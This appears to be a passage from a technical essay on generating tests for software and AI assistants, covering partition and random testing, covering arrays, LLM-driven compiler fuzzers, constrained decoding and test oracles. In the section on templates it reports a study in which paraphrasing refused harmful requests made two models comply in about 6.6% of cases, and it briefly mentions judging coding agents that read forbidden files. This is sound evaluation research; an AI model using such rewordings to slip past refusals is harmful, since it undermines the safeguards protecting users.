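Hamlet and Taylor then looked for changes that would give partition testing a clear lead. Making the failing regions more homogeneous made little difference. Shrinking the regions with high failure rates, so that random tests would seldom reach them, had a larger effect. In one version, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%. They concluded that partition testing gains only by taking more tests from places where failures can occur. A few regions with unusually high failure rates are therefore more useful than many homogeneous regions with ordinary rates.

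Partition testing is difficult because a tester must choose the regions before finding the faults. Once a fault is known, a tester can always draw a region around it, which Hamlet and Taylor compare to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it. *STADS* (2018) reports that later experiments on real programs have supported their scepticism about partition testing.

Dividing the questions by framing helps find one of the medicine assistant's two faults much more than the other. The assistant gives in whenever the speaker claims that a doctor approved more, so dividing by framing isolates this fault, and one test with that framing finds it. The other fault affects four of the 54 plain questions, those about the next dose of ibuprofen. With 96 tests, 16 for each framing, the chance of finding this fault is 71%, compared with 70% for random sampling.

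Hamlet and Taylor still regard partition testing as essential for some purposes. If a failure is catastrophic but very rare, random tests will probably miss it, and testers have to look for it deliberately. However, testers learn little from a suite designed to provoke failures about how often ordinary users will encounter them. Estimating that requires inputs that resemble normal use.

### Cover every pair

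Testing every value of every factor is easy but can miss combinations of values, and testing every combination is usually impossible. A covering array is a compromise between the two, a set of tests with complete *t*-way coverage for a chosen *t*. With *t* = 2, every permitted pair of values appears in at least one test.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that runs on three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, which makes 36 combinations. A rule about one operating system and browser removes two of them. Nine tests are enough to cover every permitted pair of values in the remaining 34, because each test sets four factors and so covers six pairs.

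The medicine model needs at least 30 tests, because there are 5 × 6 = 30 pairs of a medicine and a framing, and each test can contain only one such pair. Thirty tests are enough to cover all 117 permitted pairs if the tester uses each medicine once with each framing and chooses the speakers and request types to cover the other 87.

Random sampling takes much longer. If all 30 pairs of medicine and framing were equally likely, covering them would take about 120 tests on average. Many of those tests are spent on the last few pairs, since a generator that has covered 29 needs another 30 tests on average to hit the last one. Drawing uniformly from the 324 valid combinations takes slightly more tests to cover the pairs, about 125, because aspirin and the sleeping tablet have fewer combinations than the other medicines. Covering all 324 combinations takes about 2,060 random tests on average, while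 a tester who lists them needs 324.

Covering pairs is useful if most faults depend on only one or two factors. Qin and colleagues cite earlier analyses of fault reports from several software projects, in which pair coverage would have exposed more than 70% of the faults and three-way coverage about 90%. In a similar study, six-way coverage was enough to expose nearly all the faults. A tester can't know in advance which faults a new system has, but given these results, it seems sensible to start with small combinations.

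The array's advantage over random draws depends heavily on how many factors a fault involves. If the medicine assistant failed whenever a question combined ibuprofen with a false belief about the label, the 30-test array would be certain to find the fault, and 30 random draws would find it 68% of the time. But the assistant's actual ibuprofen fault depends on three factors: the medicine, the request type and the framing. The array contains only one plain question about ibuprofen. If the tester fills in the request types arbitrarily, that question has a one in three chance of being about the next dose, which would trigger the fault. Thirty random draws have a 31% chance of finding it, so the array gains almost nothing in this case.

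To be certain of finding the ibuprofen fault, the tester could cover every permitted set of three values. That takes at least 108 tests, because there are 108 permitted combinations of speaker, medicine and framing. The same number of random draws would find the fault 74% of the time.

Qin and colleagues tested whether coverage scores predict fault finding. They scored 295,624 test suites from eight open-source projects on several measures, then compared the scores with the faults each suite found. They concluded that *t*-way coverage is a valid predictor. Measures of how far apart or how evenly spread the tests are generally take less computation, and the best measure depends partly on the suite.

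Two suites can have the same coverage but differ in how much they repeat pairs. Another measure in the same study divides the number of different pairs a suite covers by the most a suite of that size could cover. Each test in the medicine model covers 6 pairs, so the 30-test array could cover at most 180. It covers 117 different pairs and scores 65%. A suite of 108 tests that covers the same 117 pairs would score 18%.

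### Spread the tests apart

Adaptive random testing tries to improve on random sampling without dividing the inputs into regions. The generator draws several random candidates and favours those furthest from the tests it has already run. The method assumes that failing inputs tend to lie close together. If they do, an input similar to one that passed will probably pass too.

In the medicine model, a simple measure of distance is the share of factors on which two questions differ. Suppose the tester has just tried "parent, paracetamol, next dose, plain question". Changing only the framing gives a distance of 1/4. A question in which a nurse asks for the largest dose of aspirin, framed as a story, differs on all four factors, so the method selects that question instead. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) describes several variations, which measure the distance to the nearest earlier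 test, the average distance to earlier tests or the distance to their centre. One variation uses distance to set each candidate's probability of selection, so closer candidates can still be selected.

With ten candidates for each new test, choosing the 1,000th test takes 9,990 comparisons, and choosing all 1,000 takes about five million. Doubling the suite roughly quadruples the work. Arcuri and Briand criticised adaptive random testing because a tester could use the time spent on comparisons to run more random tests. Their objection matters most when tests are very fast. At five seconds a test, 1,000 questions to the medicine assistant would take 83 minutes, and a computer could do five million simple comparisons in a small fraction of that time.

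Proportional sampling avoids the comparisons and may also find more faults. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM*, adapted it to metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs are consistent. They proved that the adapted method is never worse than random selection, however the tester draws the regions. In experiments on eight programs and 184 mutants (versions with a deliberately inserted fault), it also generally did better than adaptive random testing.

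### Compilers: from Csmith to language models

The comparisons so far assume that random testing can produce valid inputs. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, rejects nearly all random text. Compiler testers therefore have to generate inputs with some structure, and the practical question is how much structure to impose.

Csmith is the best-known example of a highly structured fuzzer. It generates random C programs that are grammatical and free of undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose result the language standard does not define. If two compilers produce different results for such a program, at least one of them is wrong. This level of validity takes a lot of work, and Csmith has more than 80,000 lines of code.

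Csmith exposed many compiler defects (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026, *FUNFUZZ*), but it later found fewer. Xia, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Fuzz4All*, cite a study that ran it for six months and found no new bugs in the latest versions of GCC and Clang, two widely used compilers. They argue that compilers are becoming immune to existing fuzzers. Such fuzzers often leave out parts of a language that are hard to model, and Csmith supports only a limited set of features up to the 2011 version of C++. It can keep producing different valid programs indefinitely, but it can't find bugs that depend on the missing features.

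Xia and colleagues replaced the handwritten rules with language models. In Fuzz4All, GPT-4 condenses the documentation for a compiler or other program into a short prompt, and a smaller model, StarCoder, writes test programs from it. They expected that reusing the same prompt would produce many similar programs, so in each round Fuzz4All adds to the prompt an example from an earlier round and an instruction, such as a request to alter that example.

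In tests on nine systems and six languages, Fuzz4All covered 36.8% more code on average than the best earlier fuzzers, even though it doesn't guarantee that the programs it generates are valid. It also found 98 bugs, of which developers had confirmed 64 as previously unknown. For these targets, a wider range of inputs helped more than a guarantee of validity.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues warn that programs generated by language models can become repetitive in style, and that early examples can influence everything that follows. Their fuzzer, FunFuzz, runs several separate searches, each starting with its own topic, such as memory allocation or control flow. It scores programs by how much new compiler code they reach, and every three hours it copies some programs from the stronger searches to the weaker ones.

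In 24-hour runs, FunFuzz covered up to 27.1% more of GCC than Fuzz4All with C programs and up to 31.0% more with C++ programs. The gains on Clang were smaller, up to 9.3% with C and 4.4% with C++. FunFuzz found 119 distinct compiler bugs, and developers confirmed 80 of them. A red-teamer could also assign topics, which is a simple form of structure, but these gains come from the topics, scoring and copying together.

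A language model can also write the generator instead of the inputs, and the generator can then produce inputs quickly without the model. *ELFUZZ* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) starts with a program that produces random text and has a language model improve it in small steps. The model may join parts of two generators, finish one that has been cut short, or fill in a few missing lines. *ELFUZZ* keeps the set of generators that together reach the most code.

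In its best results across seven benchmarks, ELFuzz covered more than five times as much code as the next-best method and triggered about three times as many artificially inserted bugs. In a 14-day run, it found five new bugs, three of them exploitable, in cvc5, a program that solves logical constraints.

In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram and Padhye (2026) asked whether a good generator still needs feedback from the program under test. Many fuzzers get this feedback through coverage guidance, saving any input that reaches new code and mutating it to make more inputs. Their system, Gentoo, gives the target's source code to a coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) and has the agent write and refine a generator.

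One of Gentoo's targets is a compiler for ChocoPy, a restricted version of Python. Some of the compiler's checks run only if a program contains a class that redefines an inherited method with different types. Random generation from a grammar rarely produces such a program. An agent that has read the source code can write a generator that deliberately includes this pattern.

The agents' generators reached more code than human-written ones on six of seven Java targets, and the difference was statistically significant on four. Coverage guidance significantly improved all the human-written generators but typically added less than 3% to the agents' results, a statistically insignificant gain. The knowledge built into the agents' generators had largely replaced coverage feedback. This fits Hamlet and Taylor's conclusion, because the agents used the source code to choose which kinds of input to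 produce more often.

### What code coverage predicts

Most of these comparisons measure code coverage, which is how many of a program's lines or branches the tests run. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision. Coverage is useful because a test can't reveal a fault in code it never runs. But running the code isn't always enough to reveal the fault. If a program divides a total by a count, for example, any test that reaches the division covers that line, but only a test with a count of zero makes it fail.

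In the terms of the earlier debate, testers who rely on coverage treat all inputs that reach the same line as one region and assume that testing any one of them is enough. Hamlet and Taylor thought their results cast doubt on this assumption, since regions based on coverage don't reflect where failures are likely.

The fuzzing results partly support using coverage to predict whether a test suite will find faults. ELFuzz and FunFuzz both covered more code than their competitors and exposed more faults, but Katis and colleagues' fuzzers gained the most coverage on a program that no tool crashed. Higher coverage makes a suite more likely to find faults, but it doesn't show that the suite has found any.

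A single coverage figure also doesn't show which code the tests reached. Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin describe two generators for a short program, one that covers 11 lines and one that covers only six, including some that the first misses. ELFuzz therefore compares the exact sets of lines covered, and keeps a generator with lower coverage if it reaches new lines.

Code coverage is of little use for language models because the same code runs for nearly every prompt. Coverage of a feature model is the closer equivalent. Qin and colleagues' results support feature-model coverage for conventional software, where the factors are things like configuration options.

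### When random tests stop finding new faults

The balance between random and structured tests can also depend on the size of the suite. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, studied programming contests, where a website accepts a submitted program if it passes hidden tests. They gave coding agents the problem statement and one correct solution, and asked for up to 50 test inputs. The agents saw neither the hidden tests nor the programs their inputs would check.

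One agent's tests exposed faults in 589 of 20,375 programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. On another 26,682 programs with known faults, each of the five agents caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. The official tests caught 93.6%, and random tests with the same limit of 50 caught 82.7%.

These findings depended on valid inputs, because a program isn't faulty if it fails on an input that the problem statement rules out. Xie and colleagues used a separate checker for each problem to reject such inputs. Across the five agents, they confirmed 906 faulty programs and dropped 1,094 others, more than half of those flagged, because every input that seemed to expose them was invalid.

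A separate comparison on 24 problems, with up to 20 tests each, examined how the number of tests mattered. Random tests did better at first. The first random test caught 65% as many faulty programs as the full random suite, while the first agent test caught 32% as many as the full agent suite. But from the sixth test onwards, each extra random test caught another 0.4% of the faulty programs on average, compared with 2.6% for each extra agent test.

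One would expect this pattern if many faults are easy to trigger and a few need special inputs. Random tests find the easy faults quickly and then mostly find them again. A short trial can therefore make random generation look better than it would over a longer run.

The methods ranked differently on a newer set of 41 problems, where language models had written the faulty programs and every faulty program had passed the sample tests. The table shows the share of 63 faulty programs that each method caught with different numbers of tests.

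| Method | 1 test | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests | 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 22.3% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 85.3% | 95.2% |
| CodeContests+ (a language model writes a generator and a validity checker) | 20.5% | 53.1% | 64.4% | 72.5% | 80.9% |
| EvalPlus-style (mutates examples from a language model) | 12.3% | 37.7% | 52.0% | 62.5% | 71.1% |
| CodeContests (mutates the sample tests) | 7.5% | 24.6% | 33.2% | 40.3% | 50.5% |
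| Simple random generator | 17.5% | 26.5% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 45.3% |

Here the agent led from the first test. The random generator again started ahead of both methods that mutate existing inputs, but one of them overtook it by the fifth test and the other by the tenth. Xie and colleagues can't explain why random tests started ahead of the agent's on one set of problems and behind on the other. They think the agents kept finding faults because their inputs were diverse, but they describe the evidence for this as an association.

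The strongest suites mixed deliberate choices with random ones. In the AtCoder experiment, the records of one agent's work show that it designed inputs around a problem-specific trap for all 106 problems, nearly always added extreme cases such as the largest allowed input, and used random generation on 52 of the problems.

Xie and colleagues also ran a comparison closer to unguided generation. On 19 of the newer problems, they asked the same language model for tests in a single request, without letting it run anything. Fifty tests from the single request caught 66.5% of the faulty programs, while 50 from the agent caught 90.3%. When the researchers combined tests from four separate requests into one suite of 50, the share rose to 79.0%, and the gap with the agent was no longer statistically significant. Some of the agent's advantage may therefore come from drawing on more varied attempts,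 which a tester can also get by asking the model several times.

The study gave every method the same number of tests but not the same amount of computing. The agents typically took 6 to 23 minutes per problem on AtCoder, far longer than a simple program needs to produce 50 random inputs. In the 24-problem comparison, one late agent test was worth about six late random tests. If each test is quick to run and check, running more random ones may make sense. If a slow system or a human judge has to assess every result, it is worth spending more time preparing a suite that keeps finding new faults.

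## Does the guarantee survive translation into natural language?

The guarantee holds in full only if a fixed template turns the chosen features into text. If a language model writes the prompt, the guarantee covers the choice of features but not the text. A grammar that restricts the model as it writes guarantees only the form of the text.

One combination from the medicine model can show the difference. In it, a carer asks a plain question about how soon an elderly relative can take the next dose of ibuprofen. The assistant's ibuprofen fault appears with this combination only if the prompt keeps the medicine, the request type and the framing.

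### Fill a template

A template is a text with gaps and a list of phrases for each gap. For this combination, it might produce "I look after my elderly mother. How soon can she take her next dose of ibuprofen?" The speaker determines the opening sentence, and the request type and medicine determine the question. The plain question framing adds nothing, while "severe pain" would add a sentence about pain. A program can write all 324 prompts from about 18 phrases, one for each value. A few phrases need variants, since "she" must become "I" when adults ask for themselves.

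Every prompt is then certain to contain the phrase for each chosen value and nothing else. A program can read the values back from the text if no two values share a phrase. The tester still has to choose phrases that mean the right thing in every combination. For instance, if a phrase is meant to express a false belief about the label, that belief has to be false for all five medicines.

The drawback is that, with one template, 108 prompts ask about the next dose in the same words, apart from the medicine and the pronouns. If the assistant answers that wording correctly but fails on "Can Mum have another one yet?", the suite won't detect the fault. Ten templates would give 3,240 prompts but would still word the question in only ten ways.

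Wording sometimes changes whether a model refuses a request. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) made small edits to harmful requests, such as replacing words with synonyms, adding an adverb or paraphrasing, and sent the edited versions to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In 167 cases, a model had refused the original request and there was at least one edited version to try. In 11 of these cases (6.6%), the model complied with an edited version that kept the harmful intent.

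The 11 cases involved 19 edited prompts, out of 1,836 that the researchers sent to both models. So the effect was real but uncommon, at least for requests that these models nearly always refuse. Three of the 19 were not pure rewordings, because their last edit replaced one social group with another. The true number could be higher, since people checked only the replies that automatic classifiers had flagged.

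### Ask a language model to write the prompt

A language model can supply the variety that templates lack. The tester puts the chosen values into an instruction and asks the model for a question that matches them. For the carer, the model might write "My mum had ibuprofen at lunch, when's she all right to have it again?"

STELLAR, the feature-based test generator for in-car assistants and general models, works this way. For navigation requests, it prompts the model to use at most 12 words, sound human, and take every feature into account. The prompt also includes ten examples, five written by hand and five retrieved from an existing collection of dialogues.

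The model may still drop, change or add a feature. For example, it might write "My mum had ibuprofen at lunch and she's in agony, when can she have more?" The added pain changes the framing, so the assistant's fault no longer appears. The test passes, and the tester wrongly records a plain question about ibuprofen as covered. If the model writes "paracetamol" instead of "ibuprofen", the oracle compares the answer with the wrong label and may report correct advice as a failure.

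To check for such errors, Sorokin and colleagues had two experts who had not helped develop STELLAR review 50 generated navigation requests. On average, the experts rated 93.5% of them valid. With so few prompts, the true rate could be from about 83% to 98%. The model could also often ignore a particular feature even if the overall rate is high. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that the text may not exactly reflect the requested features, and they give no comparable rate for their safety prompts, which a different model wrote.

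Even a 93.5% validity rate would weaken a carefully planned suite. At that rate, about 21 of the 324 medicine prompts would be invalid. The 30-test array that covers every pair of values would lose more coverage, because it contains each pairing of a medicine and a framing only once. The chance that all 30 prompts are valid would be 0.935^30, or about 13%.

Invalid prompts can also be far more common among apparent failures than in the suite as a whole. In a sample of 150 edited prompts, Moshood and colleagues found that 89.3% kept the harmful intent of the original. But among the 312 cases where an edit seemed to turn a refusal into compliance, only 28.2% clearly kept it.

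Suppose a generator writes 1,000 prompts that should be harmful, but 100 of them turn out harmless. If the model under test answers 1% of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, it answers 9 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones. Although 90% of the prompts follow the plan, only 9 of the 59 apparent failures, or 15%, involve harmful prompts.

Moshood and colleagues edited existing prompts rather than writing new ones from features, so their rates may not apply to a system like STELLAR. The selection effect should still occur there whenever losing the intended content makes a prompt easier to answer.

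A tester could have people or a second model read each prompt, identify its features and discard any that don't match the plan. This is the generate-and-reject method, and its guarantee is only as reliable as the checker. Automatic checks can miss many problems. Moshood and colleagues filtered their prompts with programs that scored grammar, naturalness and, for most edits, similarity in meaning to the original, yet people found only 66% of the sample understandable.

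Asking a model for prompts doesn't ensure varied wording either. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely word. Sorokin and colleagues set it to 0 for safety prompts and 0.2 for navigation requests. At 0, the same combination of features and examples should give nearly the same prompt every time. A higher temperature would vary the wording more, but might also make the model stray further from the requested features.

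### Constrain the model as it writes

Constrained decoding enforces a grammar while a language model generates text. The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a list of probabilities to choose each one. Before each choice, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a text the grammar allows and masks the others by setting their probabilities to zero. The tester needs a model that exposes these probabilities, such as one with downloadable weights.

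For the carer's question, the grammar might require a single question of at most 20 words that contains "ibuprofen". Every finished prompt would meet that requirement, but one could be "She can't take ibuprofen, so how soon can she have more paracetamol?", which is about the wrong medicine. The tester could rule this out by fixing everything except the opening words, but that would leave a template with one gap to fill. A grammar strict enough to fix the meaning therefore leaves the model little room for natural variety.

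The gap between form and meaning is easier to measure in computer languages. *Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models* (Vaidya, Böhme and D'Antoni, 2025) describes Germinator, a tool that generates test programs for MLIR, a framework for building compilers for small specialised languages. Germinator extracts most of its grammar from machine-readable definitions of these languages.

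| Generation method | Correct syntax | Also passes checks on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the grammar | 100% | 14.1% |
| Language model without the grammar | 4.2% | 1.4% |

The checks on meaning include whether each operation receives values of the right type. The grammar produced ten times as many fully valid programs, but 86% of the output still failed these checks.

Germinator nevertheless found 88 bugs, compared with 16 for the best competing fuzzer that works on all the same projects. One bug was a crash in the compiler's checking code, which assumed that every loop had a counter variable even though the language's definition allowed loops without one. A crash is a failure no matter how odd the program is, but an odd question about medicines may have no clearly right answer.

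### How masking distorts the choice of text

Masking also changes how often the model produces each valid text. For example, a model might begin the carer's question in one of two ways, and the grammar might require "ibuprofen" as the next word.

| Opening | Model's probability | Chance that "ibuprofen" comes next | Share with masking | Share among valid unmasked drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can she have" | 90% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
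| "How soon after" | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If the model writes freely, each opening produces a valid question in 9% of all drafts, so the two are equally common after the tester discards the invalid drafts. Masking allows both openings because either could lead to a valid question, however unlikely the model is to complete one. The model therefore still starts with "Can she have" 90% of the time, and the mask then forces it to write "ibuprofen", a word it would rarely have written there.

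Germinator's results are consistent with this kind of distortion. Without the grammar, 4.2% of programs had correct syntax and 1.4% also passed the checks on meaning, so a third of the programs with correct syntax passed. With the grammar, that share fell to 14%. It should have stayed at about a third if the grammar had only removed programs with bad syntax and left the proportions of the rest unchanged. Other differences between the two runs could also have contributed to the drop.

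Discarding invalid drafts gives the right proportions but can be very slow. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), a model was asked for 500 test scripts for the database program SQLite, and only two satisfied the required grammar.

### Correct the proportions with Monte Carlo sampling

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues correct the distortion with Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, a method that changes a sample in random steps until its probabilities approach a chosen distribution. They start with a text written under the mask. At each step they keep the text up to some point and let the model rewrite the rest, again under the mask. They then replace the old text *w* with the new text *w′* with probability

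α = min{1, [P(*w′*) · q(*w* | *w′*)] / [P(*w*) · q(*w′* | *w*)]}.

Here P(*w*) is the probability that the model would write *w* without a mask, and q(*w′* | *w*) is the probability of proposing *w′* when the current text is *w*. The rule favours texts that masking proposes too rarely. It uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so it doesn't require summing the probabilities of all valid texts, which is usually impossible.

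In the example, both questions have P = 0.09. If the model rewrites the whole question at each step, q is 0.9 for "Can she have" and 0.1 for "How soon after". A move from "Can she have" to "How soon after" has a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the sampler always accepts it. A move in the other direction has a ratio of 1/9, so the sampler accepts it one time in nine. The share of questions that begin "Can she have" falls from 90% to 76% after two steps, 63% after five and 54% after ten, and approaches 50% with further steps.

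Every intermediate text satisfies the grammar, so the tester can stop at any time without losing the guarantee. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also prove that adding steps never moves the distribution further from the target, and that it eventually converges to the target if each step has some chance of rewriting the text from the beginning.

They tried three ways of choosing where to cut the text. One always restarts from the beginning, another cuts at a random position, and the third cuts more often where the model was unsure what to write next.

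### Does the correction produce better test inputs?

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used the generated texts as seeds, the starting inputs that a mutation-based fuzzer alters. Their targets were SQLite and libxml2, a library that reads XML files. The grammars required particular features, such as a timeout setting in every SQLite script. For each method, they generated 100 seeds, gave them to the fuzzer AFL++ for an hour, and repeated the run five times. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote all the seeds except those from Grammarinator, a tool that draws random texts from a grammar without a language model.

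The table shows the average share of each program's branches that the fuzzer reached. The Monte Carlo samples used ten steps.

| Source of seeds | SQLite | libxml2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar alone (Grammarinator) | 25.0% | 8.5% |
| Language model with masking | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Monte Carlo, always starting again | 32.4% | 12.0% |
| Monte Carlo, cutting at random | 32.9% | 12.2% |
| Monte Carlo, cutting where the model was unsure | 33.7% | 12.8% |

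The purely grammar-based generator covered the least of both programs. All five sources were built to produce valid inputs, so the guarantee can't explain the differences between them. The differences came from which valid inputs each source tended to produce, and the language model evidently produced more useful ones than random expansion of the grammar did.

Of the three Monte Carlo versions, the one that always started again brought the samples closest to the model's own distribution but gave the lowest coverage, though the differences between the versions were small. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that rewriting part of a text explores variants of it, which may help a fuzzer reach more branches.

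The comparison also favours the slower methods, because every method supplied 100 seeds however long they took to generate. Ten Monte Carlo steps require about ten times as much writing as masking alone, while a grammar-based generator could have produced many thousands more seeds in the same time. The experiment shows that Monte Carlo seeds are better in equal numbers, but not that they are the best use of a given amount of computing time. It also used only one language model, two target programs and one prompt for each.

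A later method, *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), gets the proportions exactly right without a chain of rewrites. It lets the model write freely and discards invalid drafts, but it records each forbidden continuation and never allows it again. In the ibuprofen example, 18% of drafts are valid at first. After one draft beginning "Can she have", the sampler allows only "ibuprofen" to follow those words, and the chance that the next draft is valid rises to 95%. The two valid questions remain equally likely.

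On an XML task, this method needed 440 drafts to produce 100 valid files, while ordinary rejection failed to produce 100 from 2,000 drafts. After an hour of fuzzing, its seeds covered about 7,985 lines of code, compared with 7,965 for Monte Carlo sampling and 7,115 for masking. Correcting the distortion clearly improved coverage, but the two corrections performed almost equally well.

Parys and colleagues note that their method works poorly when a constraint takes effect late in a text, because each rejected draft then rules out very little. Natural-language prompts could easily have this problem. If a question must mention "ibuprofen" but may do so anywhere, almost any beginning could still lead to a valid prompt, so rejecting a draft that never mentions it rules out few others.

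### Generate structured inputs for agents

The translation problem largely disappears when the test input doesn't have to be conversation. Agents act through tools such as a database search, and much of what they read is tool results, database records and messages in a fixed format. These have definitions that specify what each value means and that a program can check, so a generator can produce the actual input directly, with its guarantee intact.

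Suppose the medicine assistant could look up a log of recent doses, each with a medicine, an amount and a time. A generator could create logs in which all the times are in the past and in the right order. It could include a log in which the carer's mother took ibuprofen just too recently to have another dose. Every test could use the same carefully written question from the carer and change only the log. A program could calculate the earliest permitted time for the next dose from the log and the label, so each test would come with a correct answer.

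Agents also change the data they read. If the assistant records a new dose, the next lookup has to show it. The interactive fuzzers that Katis and colleagues built from contracts handle such requirements, although the team tested them on conventional programs, not agents. Open conversation has no comparable rule about what a user may say next. Free text inside a structured record, such as a nurse's note or the body of an email, also has the translation problem.

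In recent work on diversity-guided testing, for example, Sorokin and colleagues tested assistants that control a car's windows, lights, temperature, fan and seat heating. Each test uses 18 variables to specify the state the car should be in afterwards. If the temperature is set in whole degrees from 16 to 26, these variables allow about 23 million states, though each request concerns at most three parts of the car.

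After the assistant has acted, a program compares the car's final state with the target and checks that the assistant didn't change anything the user hadn't mentioned. The program can detect that a window is still open without anyone having to interpret the assistant's reply. The description of the tests gives the starting state as fixed in one place and varied in another.

A language model still has to write the user's request in natural language from the target state. In a preliminary check, 96% of these requests were valid. An invalid request can produce a false failure. For example, if the target state includes a closed rear window but the request doesn't mention it, an assistant that does exactly what the user asked will fail the comparison with the target state.

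A 4% error rate can be serious when real failures are rare. Sorokin and colleagues used about 900 tests per run, so 4% would be about 36 invalid requests. On one of the two car-control systems, random testing found an average of 16 to 40 failures per run, depending on the language model. Not every invalid request causes a failure, but a tester would need to read the failing requests before trusting the failure count.

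Comparing car states also leaves out what the assistant tells the driver. The assistant might close the correct window and then give a confusing answer, so Sorokin and colleagues used another language model to judge the replies.

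## What counts as a failure when correct behaviour is hard to specify?

A test reveals a failure only if an oracle detects it. Nothing crashes when the medicine assistant recommends too much medicine or wrongly refuses to answer. A program can check much of what an assistant does through tools. But every available oracle for plain-language advice is sometimes wrong, and these errors can make a test suite seem to find more kinds of failure than it does.

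Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is a means of judging whether a program behaved correctly. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, sort oracles by what that judgement is based on. A specified oracle compares behaviour with a formal specification. A derived oracle uses other evidence, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between outputs. An implicit oracle looks for obvious faults such as crashes. If none of these is adequate, a person has to decide.

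Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both. A crash detector is nearly complete, because correct programs rarely crash. But it is far from sound, because it would accept every reply the medicine assistant gave, correct or not.

The behaviour specification can also be too weak. An assistant that refuses every question satisfies a rule against recommending more than the labelled dose. To catch wrongful refusals, the tester needs a second rule, such as requiring the assistant to state the labelled dose when asked. *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) measured harmful replies and refusals separately in seven models. The Llama 2 models stood out for rarely producing harmful replies and for often refusing.

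### Check the resulting state

A program can check what the assistant has recorded in the dose log from the previous section. If the carer asks the assistant to add another ibuprofen tablet for her mother, the program can tell from the label whether the new entry comes too soon. It can also catch a wrongful refusal, because an entry that should be there is missing.

The check misses the error if the assistant says "she can have another one now" and records nothing, because the log is still correct and the test passes even though the advice is wrong. The program also has to compare enough of the state. If it checks only the gap between the last two entries, an assistant could pass by deleting the earlier entry.

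### Compare the answers to related prompts

Metamorphic testing checks whether the answers to related inputs fit together, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to either. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the idea to 1998 and illustrates it with a program that squares numbers. Nobody has to know the square of 3,847 to know that −3,847 should give the same result. In general, a metamorphic relation has the form

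R_in(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ R_out(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

If two inputs are related in a specified way, their outputs must also be related in a specified way. One such relation can serve as the oracle for any number of generated tests.

A tester can easily build such pairs from a feature model. The framing of a question about medicines should not change the labelled dose or the time until the next dose, so the tester can compare the answer to each plain question with the answers to the same question in the other five framings. The 54 plain questions give 270 pairs. The assistant's two faults would make the answers disagree in at least 66 of them. In 50, the assistant accepts a claim that a doctor approved more, and in 16, it answers the plain question about ibuprofen wrongly and the reframed one correctly.

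A different relation, which changes only the speaker, would miss the ibuprofen fault. The assistant gives the same short gap to an adult asking for themselves and to a nurse asking for an adult patient, so the two wrong answers match and the test passes.

Consistent errors are common in practice. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier papers and used 36 of them in about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tasks included answering questions and rating a text's sentiment. The original inputs came with correct answers, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of oracle.

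| | Answer to the original input was correct | Answer to the original input was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

The relations missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers to original inputs, although some of those answers may have been acceptable alternatives to the one in the dataset. The relations also exposed problems that checking original answers against the dataset could not. In 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation still broke, probably because the model answered the altered input incorrectly.

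Cho and colleagues then checked 967 broken relations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the input too much or too little. One "misspelling" turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms occurred when the program that compared the answers treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different. Comparing answers about medicine would raise a similar problem, because a good reply to someone in severe pain may add advice to see a doctor. The program should therefore extract the dose or the time and compare only that.

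### Ask a judge

A judge is a language model or classifier used as an oracle, and it can evaluate any reply. It can detect spoken advice that never reaches the log and errors that the assistant makes consistently. The tester can give the judge the label and ask whether the reply recommends too much.

Researchers usually assess a judge by how often it agrees with people, and correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

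κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Here P_o is the share of cases on which the two agree and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When failures are rare, κ can be low even if the two agree on most cases. If a person marks two replies in 100 as failures and the judge marks two different ones, they agree on 96% of the replies, but κ is about −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports this effect in tests of coding agents. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a κ of 0.85 on whether agents had read files they shouldn't, but about zero on two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred.

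Automatic judging is hard in red-teaming because attacks can produce strange replies unlike those used to validate the judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, from four open-weight models under five attack methods. People considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than guessing.

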